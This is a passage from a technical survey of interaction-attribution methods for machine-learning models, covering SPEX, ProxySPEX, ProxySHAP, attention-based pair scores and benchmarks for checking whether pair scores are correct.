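Real models have many nonzero coefficients, so SPEX first has to separate them. It draws eight random groups of inputs and runs the model on all 256 masks that their combinations produce. A Fourier transform of the outputs yields 256 sums, and each of the model's coefficients falls into one of them. If 100 coefficients are large, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum. Repeating the runs with the odd-or-even groups then identifies which set of inputs that coefficient belongs to. SPEX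 does this for three independent draws of the eight groups. After identifying a coefficient in one draw, SPEX subtracts it from the sums in the other two, which often leaves another large coefficient alone in its sum.

For 1,000 inputs, this takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs, since each draw uses the original masks and 55 altered versions. For 20 inputs, it takes 21,504 runs. With fewer than 15 inputs, evaluating every subset takes fewer runs than this method.

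### SPEX's results

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews of 8 to about 2,000 words, using the sentiment classifier DistilBERT. They also used it to explain a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 100 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. They treated each sentence as an input in HotpotQA and each word as an input in DROP.

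The next table shows how well the scores predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks, as the share of variance explained ($R^2$). The other columns are for Banzhaf values, which score only single inputs, and second-order Faith-Banzhaf, which adds pairs:

| Inputs | Single inputs | Singles and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
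| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

The paper highlights a gain of about 20% over single-input methods. This matches the result on the longest reviews, where $R^2$ rises from 0.59 to 0.71. Where the pair regression was feasible, it came close to SPEX, and it was slightly better on medium-length HotpotQA questions. So SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs on inputs too long for the pair regression.

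In the longest reviews, SPEX found only about 82 nonzero coefficients on average, so nearly all pairs of words had a Banzhaf score of exactly zero. A zero score does not rule out an interaction, because SPEX can miss weak ones.

HotpotQA comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions contained more of these sentences than those of third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, at every number of runs tested. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. (A later section explains why agreement with human labels is weak evidence about a model.)

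*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered a modified trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered correctly only 8% of the time. Single-input scores highlighted the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among four words, which were "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the failure rate dropped to near zero. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking chart, although a fairer comparison would also have tried replacing four other words.

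### ProxySPEX: learning the model with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs of a large language model take a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if three words interact strongly, pairs of them usually do too. The researchers checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 images with captions, using SPEX fits with an $R^2$ above 0.9. They took the sets of inputs with the strongest coefficients and removed one input at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest. This supports the assumption for inputs that SPEX explains well, but it can't show how common non-hierarchical interactions are in other inputs.

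ProxySPEX runs the model with random sets of inputs masked and trains a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the output from which inputs are unmasked. The surrogate consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the remaining error of the earlier ones. Each split in a tree tests only one input, so a tree finds an interaction most easily when one of the inputs also has an effect by itself.

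The Fourier coefficients can be read from the finished trees. Suppose a tree first asks whether "not" is in place, then whether "good" is, and ends in the four outputs of the "not good" example. Each branch of the first question has two coefficients:

| Branch | Empty set | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" absent (outputs 0 and 3) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| "not" present (outputs −1 and −2) | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Half the sum of each column gives the coefficients without "not", which are 0 and −0.5. Half the difference, top minus bottom, gives those with "not", which are 1.5 for "not" alone and −1 for the pair. These are the values calculated earlier. (The paper's conversion table multiplies the coefficient by −2 to get a Banzhaf interaction score, but this is correct only for single inputs. For pairs, the factor is 4.)

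Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. On the reviews and images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth of SPEX's model runs to reach the same $R^2$. Total time fell by less, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the images, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across the four datasets, ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was roughly 15 to 25% higher than that of a sparse regression on single inputs.

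The inputs can also be parts of the network. In one experiment, researchers switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, mattered more in the later layers. The model stayed more accurate when ProxySPEX was used to choose which heads to remove than when single-head scores were used.

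### ProxySHAP and its correction

ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, also trains boosted trees on random masks but skips the Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as $4^d$ for trees of depth $d$. Every leaf of a tree has a value $c$, a set of inputs that must be present to reach it, and a set that must be absent. Its contribution to a pair's Shapley interaction score is

$$\pm\,\frac{c}{(a+b+1)\binom{a+b}{a}}$$

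where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of other inputs that must be present and absent. The sign is negative if the leaf requires exactly one member of the pair to be absent. A leaf that doesn't involve both members contributes nothing. For a leaf with a value of 3 that requires inputs 1, 2 and 3, the pair (1,2) gets 3/2 = 1.5, the same share of a three-way effect as in the section on averaging. Similar formulas give Banzhaf, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores from the same trees, so changing the index requires no new model runs.

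The result is exact for the trees, but the trees only approximate the model. ProxySHAP can correct for this by splitting the model into two parts:

$$v=\hat v+(v-\hat v)$$

The pair score for a sum of functions is the sum of their pair scores, so the score for $v$ is the score for the trees, $\hat v$, plus the score for their errors, $v - \hat v$. ProxySHAP estimates the error score with SHAP-IQ, using the model runs it already has. SHAP-IQ's noise is proportional to the size of the function it is applied to, so this estimate is much less noisy than applying SHAP-IQ to the model directly. If the errors are a tenth as large as the model's outputs, the noise is about a tenth as large.

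The correction can still make the estimates worse, because its variance grows with the number of inputs, $n$. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 inputs. For longer inputs, the number of runs should be far above $n$ for pairs and far above $n^2$ for triples. In their experiments, "far above" meant more than 10,000 runs for medium-sized inputs, which is over 160 times $n$ for 60 inputs. With 35,000 runs, the correction improved Shapley pair scores for up to 90 inputs, but Banzhaf pair scores only for up to about 35.

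The comparison of estimators covered 54 datasets, with 30 predictions explained in each. ProxySHAP had the lowest relative error for most datasets and budgets, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ could beat it at around 30 inputs if the budget was large. For more than 1,000 inputs, ProxySHAP worked much better with 2,000 shallow trees than with the standard 100 deeper ones.

These results provide little evidence about long texts. The only language dataset has 14 inputs, and the three datasets with more than 1,000 inputs are tables. The models explained on those three are boosted trees, which gives a tree surrogate an advantage. The researchers acknowledge this and also tested neural networks, but the networks with exact scores had at most 35 inputs. They also ran ProxySPEX with default tree settings, although it normally tunes them.

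The largest neural test used the image-text model CLIP on 200 image-caption pairs with about 60 to 72 inputs each. Computing exact scores was infeasible, so the researchers judged the estimates by adding and removing inputs in order of estimated importance and measuring the gap between the two resulting curves. With 1,000 to 100,000 model runs, ProxySHAP gave better results for its computing time than ProxySPEX and the linear regression from an earlier study. The correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the results.

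### Tensor networks for graphs

Trees do not use the order or connections of the inputs. For molecules and other graphs, Heidari and Rabusseau build a tensor network, a surrogate that follows the graph's connections. Each node has a table with one number for every combination of its own state (present or removed) and the signals it exchanges with its neighbours. Multiplying the tables and summing over all signals gives the predicted output for any subset of nodes. If 20 atoms have at most three neighbours each and every connection has four possible signals, the tables hold at most 2,560 numbers, compared with more than a million outputs for all subsets. The design assumes that distant nodes influence each other only through the nodes between them.

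On two sets of graphs with up to 20 nodes, the estimated pair scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 and 0.97 to the exact ones (1 means the same pattern). The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer model runs than permutation sampling or SHAP-IQ to reach a similarity of 0.95. But training the surrogate can be slow. In one comparison, a single explanation took 198 seconds, compared with 12 for an exact algorithm designed for graph networks. Averaged over repeated queries about the same graph, the surrogate became faster somewhere between 20 and 50 queries.

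### When the assumptions fail

Some simple rules are not sparse in the Fourier sense. If the output is 1 only when ten particular words are all present, the rule has one nonzero Möbius coefficient but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. SPEX will probably find none of them. Trees will also be hard to fit, since 5,000 random masks contain only about five in which all ten words are present.

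Decision trees can also miss interactions such as an "exclusive or", in which neither input has an average effect on its own, so splitting on either one first does not improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones, and boosted trees performed poorly on it.

A low $R^2$ on held-out masks is the usual warning sign of poor estimates. On DROP, SPEX left between a third and a half of the variance unexplained, so its list of interactions was far from complete. If $R^2$ stays low as the number of runs grows, the model probably has many weak interactions or a structure that the method can't represent. Another warning sign is that pairs change rank with a new random seed.

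A high $R^2$ does not guarantee accurate pair scores, though. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, a surrogate with only single-input scores reached an $R^2$ of 0.84, even though it gives every pair a score of zero. Heidari and Rabusseau give the same warning about $R^2$. They prove that if a surrogate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ on any subset, its Shapley pair scores are off by at most $4\varepsilon$. But $R^2$ measures the average error, and the largest error may be much bigger. A surrogate that missed the ten-word rule would be wrong about the complete text, but this would hardly lower its $R^2$ because the rule applies to only one random mask in 1,024.

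Two helpful checks take little compute. The first compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs for the complete text and for versions with one or two words masked. The second directly samples the mixed differences of the ten strongest pairs, which takes 4,000 runs at 100 contexts per pair. Adding a few pairs with an estimated score of zero can reveal interactions that the estimator missed.

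### Choosing an estimator

The boundaries in this table are approximate. They are based on the run counts and benchmarks above, and the evidence is most limited for long texts.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Up to about 14 inputs, or 20 with a fast model | Exact calculation from all subsets |
| A few chosen pairs, any length | Direct sampling of their mixed differences |
| 15 to 30 inputs, a few thousand runs | ProxySHAP with the correction |
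| Around 30 inputs, many more runs than unknowns | KernelSHAP-IQ, compared with ProxySHAP |
| 30 to 100 inputs, fewer than 10,000 runs | ProxySHAP without the correction |
| 100 to 1,000 inputs, thousands of runs | ProxySPEX, or ProxySHAP with many shallow trees and no correction |
| Up to about 1,000 inputs, tens of thousands of runs, smaller interactions possibly absent | SPEX |
| A graph with mostly local effects and repeated queries | Tensor network |

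If a document has more than 1,000 tokens, grouping the tokens into sentences will usually help more than using a better estimator. If the model takes a tenth of a second per run, 10,000 runs take about 17 minutes without parallel processing, and the time needed to fit the surrogate becomes less important.

Most of these methods are available in shapiq, an open-source Python library for Shapley values and interactions. It contains permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ, and Butler and colleagues have added SPEX and ProxySPEX. The library tunes the trees in ProxySPEX by default. Thies and colleagues provide ProxySHAP in a separate package built on shapiq. shapiq also includes stored model outputs for short texts and images, so users can compare an estimator with exact scores before applying it to their own model.

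## Pair scores read from attention

The methods described so far run the model on altered inputs, take derivatives, or do both. During an ordinary run, a transformer also computes a number for every pair of positions, the attention weight $a_{ij}$ that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Each attention head computes its own table of these weights. BERT-base, the standard smaller version of BERT, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a text of 128 tokens yields 144 tables of 16,384 weights. An attention-derived score condenses these tables into one number per pair.

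### Averaging the tables

The simplest method averages over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The score has a direction, because $i$ may attend to $j$ more than $j$ attends to $i$. In models that generate text from left to right, the score in one direction is always zero. An analyst who wants a single number can add the two scores or keep the larger.

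Averaging over all heads can hide a high weight from a single specialised head. Suppose one head of BERT-base assigns a pair a weight of 0.9 and the other 143 assign it zero. The pair's average is 0.9/144, or about 0.006, which is lower than the 0.008 average of a pair that receives only the uniform weight of 1/128 in every head. Keeping only the heads that matter for the task avoids this problem, and attention attribution, described below, can identify them.

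Another problem is that after the first layer, the vector at position $j$ contains information from other positions, so a weight on position $j$ in the eighth layer, for example, is only partly a weight on token $j$.

### Attention rollout

To trace attention back to the input tokens, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, multiply the tables through the layers. A transformer layer adds the result of its attention step to the vector that was already there, which they represent by mixing each head-averaged table $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$:

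$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from position $i$ in the last layer to token $j$, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. Suppose a two-layer model classifies the text "not good" from an extra token at the start. In the first layer, "good" attends only to "not". In the second, the extra token attends only to "good". Every other token in each layer attends only to itself. The extra token never attends directly to "not", but its rollout is ½ for itself, ¼ for "good" and ¼ for "not".

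Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from a position to each token. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows, so in the example the extra token, "good" and "not" all get ½. Attention flow takes much longer to compute because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

Two tests compared attention with the importance of single tokens, not pairs. In a six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, the final layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of replacing each token, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The gain was much smaller in a sentiment model, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

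For pairs, rollout has a more basic weakness. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood and other clinical measurements. They averaged the rollout over the test data and measured how much its rows differ, using

$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

A value of 0 means that every position draws on the inputs in the same proportions, so the table ranks single inputs but contains no information about which inputs belong together. The last column gives the value we would get if all positions in a layer attended identically. The rows would then differ only because of the identity matrices, whose share halves with every layer.

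| Layers | $\kappa$ in the trained models | $\kappa$ with identical attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The trained models come close to this extreme, although their accuracy hardly changed with depth. Models whose positions attend to very different places would keep more information about pairs, so the exact figures may not hold for text. Subtracting the average row isolates what remains, but at 20 layers that is only about a millionth.

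Rollout also gives the same scores whichever output the analyst wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates each image patch's contribution regardless of which class the model predicts. In left-to-right models, rollout favours early tokens because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this first.

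### Weighting by value vectors

An attention weight determines how much of a value vector a position receives, but the vector itself may be large or small. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score the length of what arrives:

$$\bigl\lVert a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\bigr\rVert,\qquad \tilde v_j=(x_jW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ before the attention step, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is the head's output matrix. In BERT, the separator tokens between passages receive very large attention weights but have short value vectors, so they contribute little information. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for these tokens. Common words also have shorter vectors, which reduces their influence, while attention weights have almost no relation to word frequency.

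Length ignores direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the sum $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\tilde v_j$:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\,a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}=a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

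These contributions add up to 1 and can be negative. If the weighted vectors from three tokens are (3, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), their sum is (2, 1) and the contributions are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.2. Scores based on length alone would be equal for the second and third tokens. With several heads, $o_i$ is the sum over all heads, which makes the heads comparable.

Attention and contribution differ most clearly for the first token of a text. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, this token receives 71% of all attention on average but accounts for only 14% of the contributions. A raw attention score would make it the strongest partner of almost every other token. The first token still affects the model's predictions, however. Its value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens, and predictions steadily worsened as Cunningham and Cirone shrank that vector towards zero. They conclude that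 the first token cancels the combined effect of many small, uninformative weights. It also takes up weight that other tokens would otherwise receive, an effect no contribution score includes.

Cunningham and Cirone removed high-scoring tokens from four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the tokens ranked highest by contribution weights did the most damage, followed by those ranked highest by the two length-based scores and then by raw attention. The test favours their method somewhat, because they removed a token by setting its value vectors to zero, and the score measures those same vectors. They also averaged each token's contributions over all later positions, so they did not test the ranking of pairs.

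A contribution weight describes the output of one attention layer, but later layers may use only part of that output. If the rest of the model uses only the second number in (2, 1), the third token alone determines the model's output, even though its contribution is 0.2.

### Attention attribution

Gradients can connect attention to the model's final output. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the input. They treat the output $F$ as a function of a layer's weights $A$ and scale these up from zero:

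$$\mathrm{Attr}_{ij}^{(h)}=a_{ij}^{(h)}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial a_{ij}^{(h)}}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{a_{ij}^{(h)}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\bigl(\tfrac{k}{m}A\bigr)}{\partial a_{ij}^{(h)}}$$

The calculation uses $m=20$ steps along a path that starts with no token attending to any other. Halfway along the path, each position's weights add up to one half, which never happens in a normal run. The method produces a signed score for every link between two positions, and summing over heads gives one table per layer. For 128 tokens, the calculation took about a second on BERT-base. In an example where BERT had to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, the links to separator tokens had large attention weights but small attributions. The links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the largest attributions.

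Ye and colleagues add up the attributions over all heads and layers to get one score per pair. They scale the attention weights one layer at a time and let the model compute the weights in the other layers as usual. They found that scaling all layers at once can distort the lower layers' scores, because it stops those layers from affecting the attention weights in the higher ones.

Attribution also provides a way to select heads. Hao and colleagues rate a head by its strongest link, averaged over 200 examples:

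$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\max_{i,j}\mathrm{Attr}_{ij}^{(h)}\bigr]$$

The ranking was tested by removing the lowest-rated attention heads. With 10% of the heads left, BERT correctly classified about 60% of the sentence pairs in a three-way inference task, compared with about 40% when an older gradient-based method ranked the heads. The important heads were largely the same in three tasks that compare sentences but different in sentiment classification, so the heads have to be selected again for each kind of task.

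Some models use cross-attention, in which the positions of one sequence attend to those of another. *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts whether an immune receptor binds a protein fragment. The method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative results to zero and averages over heads. The resulting table has an entry for each pair of receptor and fragment residues, which could serve as a pair score. The two sequences usually differ in length, so the table isn't square and can't be multiplied through the layers as in rollout. The method therefore splits the table into one score per residue for each sequence, which discards the pair information.

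### Shapley values computed over attention weights

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, use a similar table, averaged over all layers and heads:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}\max\Bigl(0,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}}\Bigr)$$

Computing the table $M$ takes one forward and one backward pass. The method then uses the table to define the value $v(S)$ of a set of tokens $S$, without running the model on altered texts, and computes Shapley values from $v$. The first version of $v(S)$ adds up the entries from the classification token to the members of $S$. The second adds up $M_{ij}+M_{ji}$ over all pairs in $S$, and the third adds up the larger of the two entries for each pair.

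None of these games can be used to find a new interaction. The first is additive, so every mixed difference is zero. In the other two, when at least two other tokens are present, the mixed difference of a pair is its number in the table. Eggen and colleagues use the games only to score single tokens. For long texts they sample sets of tokens in the third game, because they consider the maximum nonlinear. Sampling is unnecessary, because the maximum is taken over two fixed numbers for each pair. This means $v$ is still a sum over pairs, and a token's Shapley value is half the sum of its pair numbers plus a small correction for how the game treats single tokens.

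An earlier proof has a similar limit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, show that attention flows within one layer are Shapley values, but that raw attention and rollout are not when tokens receive unequal attention. In their game for flows, the payoff is the total flow, computed once for the whole text. Removing a token subtracts only that token's flow, so the game is additive and has no interactions. Any list of numbers can be presented as Shapley values in this way, using a game whose payoff is the sum of the included numbers. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends the method to models that generate text, calls the correspondence between flows and Shapley values trivial.

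### Why attention and joint effects can differ

Suppose one position, the query, attends equally to tokens $i$, $j$ and a neutral token, with values of 1, 1 and 0. Its output $o$ is the average of the values. When the analyst removes a token from the attention step, the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. The output is then 2/3 with both $i$ and $j$ in place, 1/2 with either one and 0 with neither. The mixed difference is

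$$\tfrac23-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+0=-\tfrac13$$

although $i$ and $j$ never attend to each other. They interact because they compete for the query's attention. If the analyst instead replaces a token with a stand-in that keeps its weight but has a value of 0, the outputs are 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, and the interaction disappears.

Attention attribution doesn't detect this competition because it changes the weights directly, without letting them readjust. It gives 1/3 each to the links from the query to $i$ and to $j$, and zero to the pair $(i,j)$.

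Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a stronger case, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the same three values. Removing either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because the other takes over its weight. Removing both lowers it to 0, so the mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Gradients miss the effect too if they pass through the softmax, the function that turns raw scores $u_j$ into weights $a_j$. With $g_j=\partial z/\partial a_j$ for a model output $z$,

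$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial u_j}=a_j\sum_{k\ne j}a_k(g_j-g_k)$$

This is zero when all positions with substantial weight have the same $g$, even if they matter a lot together. Edin and colleagues found cases close to this in every text they tested, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per text depending on the model and dataset. Disabling the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of disabling each alone. To address this, they flatten the softmax during the backward pass, so that the gradient approximates the effect of removing the competing positions together. This is the right quantity only if the change being studied would affect all of those positions at once.

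A pair can also have a large attention weight but no interaction. If position $i$ gives token $j$ a large, fixed weight and the model only adds the tokens' contributions, the mixed difference is zero. An interaction would appear if the weight depended on both tokens, as it can when the query at $i$ is compared with the key at $j$.

Later layers can change the result again. Here a feed-forward unit processes the output $o$ of the three-token example, with the tokens again removed from the attention step:

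| Final output | Both in place | Only $i$ or only $j$ | Neither | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $o$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/3 |
| $\max(0,3o-1)$ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| $\max(0,6o-3)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

All three models have the same attention weights, so no score computed from the weights or the value vectors can distinguish them. Gradient-based scores can, because gradients pass through the feed-forward unit, but they still assign the credit to the query's links with $i$ and $j$.

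### What attention-derived scores offer

Their main advantage is that they take less compute. Computing every pair's mixed difference in a single context takes at least one model run per pair, while one run gives the attention weights for all pairs. Scores that don't use gradients also need no stand-in for missing words, so the model never has to be run on partly masked text.

| Score | Passes through the model | Specific to the explained output | Signed |
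|---|---|---|---|
| Average weights, rollout | 1 forward | no | no |
| Length of weighted value vectors | 1 forward | no | no |
| Contribution weights | 1 forward | no | yes |
| Weights times positive gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | yes | no |
| Attention attribution, 20 steps | 20 forward and backward, or 20 per layer | yes | yes |

An attention link also belongs to a particular layer and head, whereas a mixed difference for "not" and "good" doesn't show where the model combines the two words. After finding a strong mixed difference, an analyst can use attention to look for heads that connect the two words directly and for positions that attend to both, then disable those links and compute the mixed difference again. If it shrinks, the links carry at least part of the interaction.

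## Testing whether pair scores are right

A single prediction can have a dozen tables of pair scores, and nobody has a list of the true interactions in a large network to check them against. For short inputs, an analyst can compare an estimate with the exact value of its index, but this tests only the estimator. To test whether the scores describe the model, researchers have used models with known interactions, predictions about new inputs, human knowledge of the task, and repeated calculations with one thing changed.

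### Planted interactions

Janizek and colleagues tested integrated Hessians on simulated data with ten inputs. They applied a function, such as a product, to each of 20 of the 45 possible input pairs and used a weighted sum of the results as the label. A small network learned to predict the label almost perfectly, so the pairs with the largest weights should get the highest scores.

To compare rankings, Janizek and colleagues adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain, which removes whatever a method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how much worse it gets. Removing both inputs of a pair would be misleading. In $x_1+x_2+0.1x_3x_4$, with all inputs at 1, only $x_3$ and $x_4$ interact. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 0.1, while setting $x_1$ and $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 2. A method would therefore score better for choosing a pair that doesn't interact. Janizek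 and colleagues instead multiplied the chosen pair's term in the label by random noise and retrained the network. The error grew faster when the ranking was better.

Integrated Hessians beat the plain Hessian, Neural Interaction Detection, Archipelago's detection score and one other heuristic on all five types of pair function, and matched the sampled Shapley indices. However, all 20 interactions in a run had the same form. For products, integrated Hessians assigns exactly half of the mixed difference to the pair and the other half to single features, so the split doesn't affect the ranking. Mixing products with terms such as $x_1^{100}x_2$ would have been a harder test.

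A trained network may also fail to learn a planted interaction or learn one that isn't in the true function. Oh therefore ran each synthetic experiment twice. The first run applied the explanation method to the true function, so any error came from the method. The second applied it to a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network fitted to noisy samples of that function, so errors could also come from the models.

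The correct pair score depends on the baseline, even when the function is known. For a product of two inputs, Oh's reference value is $(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the inputs' averages. If both averages are 0.5, the correct score at (0.8, 0.3) is −0.06, but with a baseline of zero it is +0.24.

### Networks that learned a grammar

Sums of pair functions are much simpler than language. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained networks to tell well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones in three artificial languages:

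- In the first, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. A corrupted string has one of the first two changed, as when "aabcb" becomes "cabcb".
- The second consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". A corrupted string has one wrong bracket.
- The third consists of palindromes, with a separate set of symbols for the second half, such as "abBA".

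The strings had at most 18 or 20 symbols. The reported results are for a small one-layer recurrent network, and transformers gave similar results. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training and test strings, which Jumelet and Zuidema take as good evidence that the networks had learned the rules and not a shortcut.

The two matching symbols should then interact most. For each symbol that has a partner, the researchers ranked its pair scores with all the others and recorded where the true partner came, from 0 for last to 1 for first. Random scores average about 0.5. They tested methods from the earlier sections and "group ablation", the change in output when both symbols are removed from the full string. They also varied the stand-in:

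| Language and stand-in | Group ablation | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical first symbols** | | | | | |
| Zeros | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| **Brackets** | | | | | |
| Zeros | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
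| The other type of bracket | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Well-formed strings | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Random symbols, by frequency | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Random symbols, by frequency at that position | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Symbols drawn jointly from training strings | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | – | – |
| The same, but fitting the symbols still in place | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | – |

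The choice of stand-in often affected the results more than the choice of method. On brackets, the Shapley interaction index ranged from near chance to perfect depending on the stand-in. In the first language, integrated Hessians did perfectly and Archipelago did poorly when the stand-ins were well-formed strings, and the reverse was true with corrupted strings. On palindromes, every method in the table scored between 0.36 and 0.51 with zeros as stand-ins, but group ablation and both Shapley indices were essentially perfect with well-formed strings. The squared second derivative, which needs no stand-in, scored 0.93 in the first language but only 0.41 on brackets.

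Zeros probably did badly because the networks had never seen them in training. Perfect accuracy on strings doesn't measure how a network treats an input that isn't a string.

Swapping the bracket type works well because it turns one matched pair into another. Suppose a network outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for all others. Changing one bracket of "([])" breaks the string, but changing both round brackets gives "[[]]", which is well formed. With the other brackets left unchanged, a matched pair has a mixed difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Any other pair has 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because changing both brackets also breaks the string. Brackets that don't match each other therefore interact too, and the test only checks that matched pairs rank higher.

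Group ablation's perfect score is harder to explain. The paper's formula subtracts the output after removal from the output before it, which gives a matched pair a score of 1 − 1 = 0 and every other pair a score of 1. This would rank the matched pair last, so the experiment presumably used the opposite sign. An analyst who didn't know the grammar could not tell whether the highest or the lowest score marked the matched pair.

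Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and integrated Hessians consistently fail, but each has a perfect score in the table. The test also ranked Archipelago's attribution score, which measures a group's contribution, rather than its detection score, which measures interaction.

They then tried a language model, RoBERTa, trained further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. The sentences had at most 14 tokens, and the expected partner of each word was the word it depends on in a parse tree. The best results were 0.76 for group ablation with padding tokens and 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index with zeros. Zeros were therefore among the best replacements here, although they had been the worst for brackets and palindromes. Group ablation scored at chance (0.49) with jointly drawn replacements, which had been perfect for palindromes.

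Either the results from small grammars don't carry over to language models, or RoBERTa relies less on these dependencies than expected. The experiment can't show which is true, because nobody knows which word pairs RoBERTa uses. Scores also fell as sentences got longer, so methods need to be compared on the same sentences.

### Predicting the model's outputs

Without a known answer, an analyst can still test whether the scores predict what the model does. The usual measure is the share of variance explained on subsets that played no part in computing the scores:

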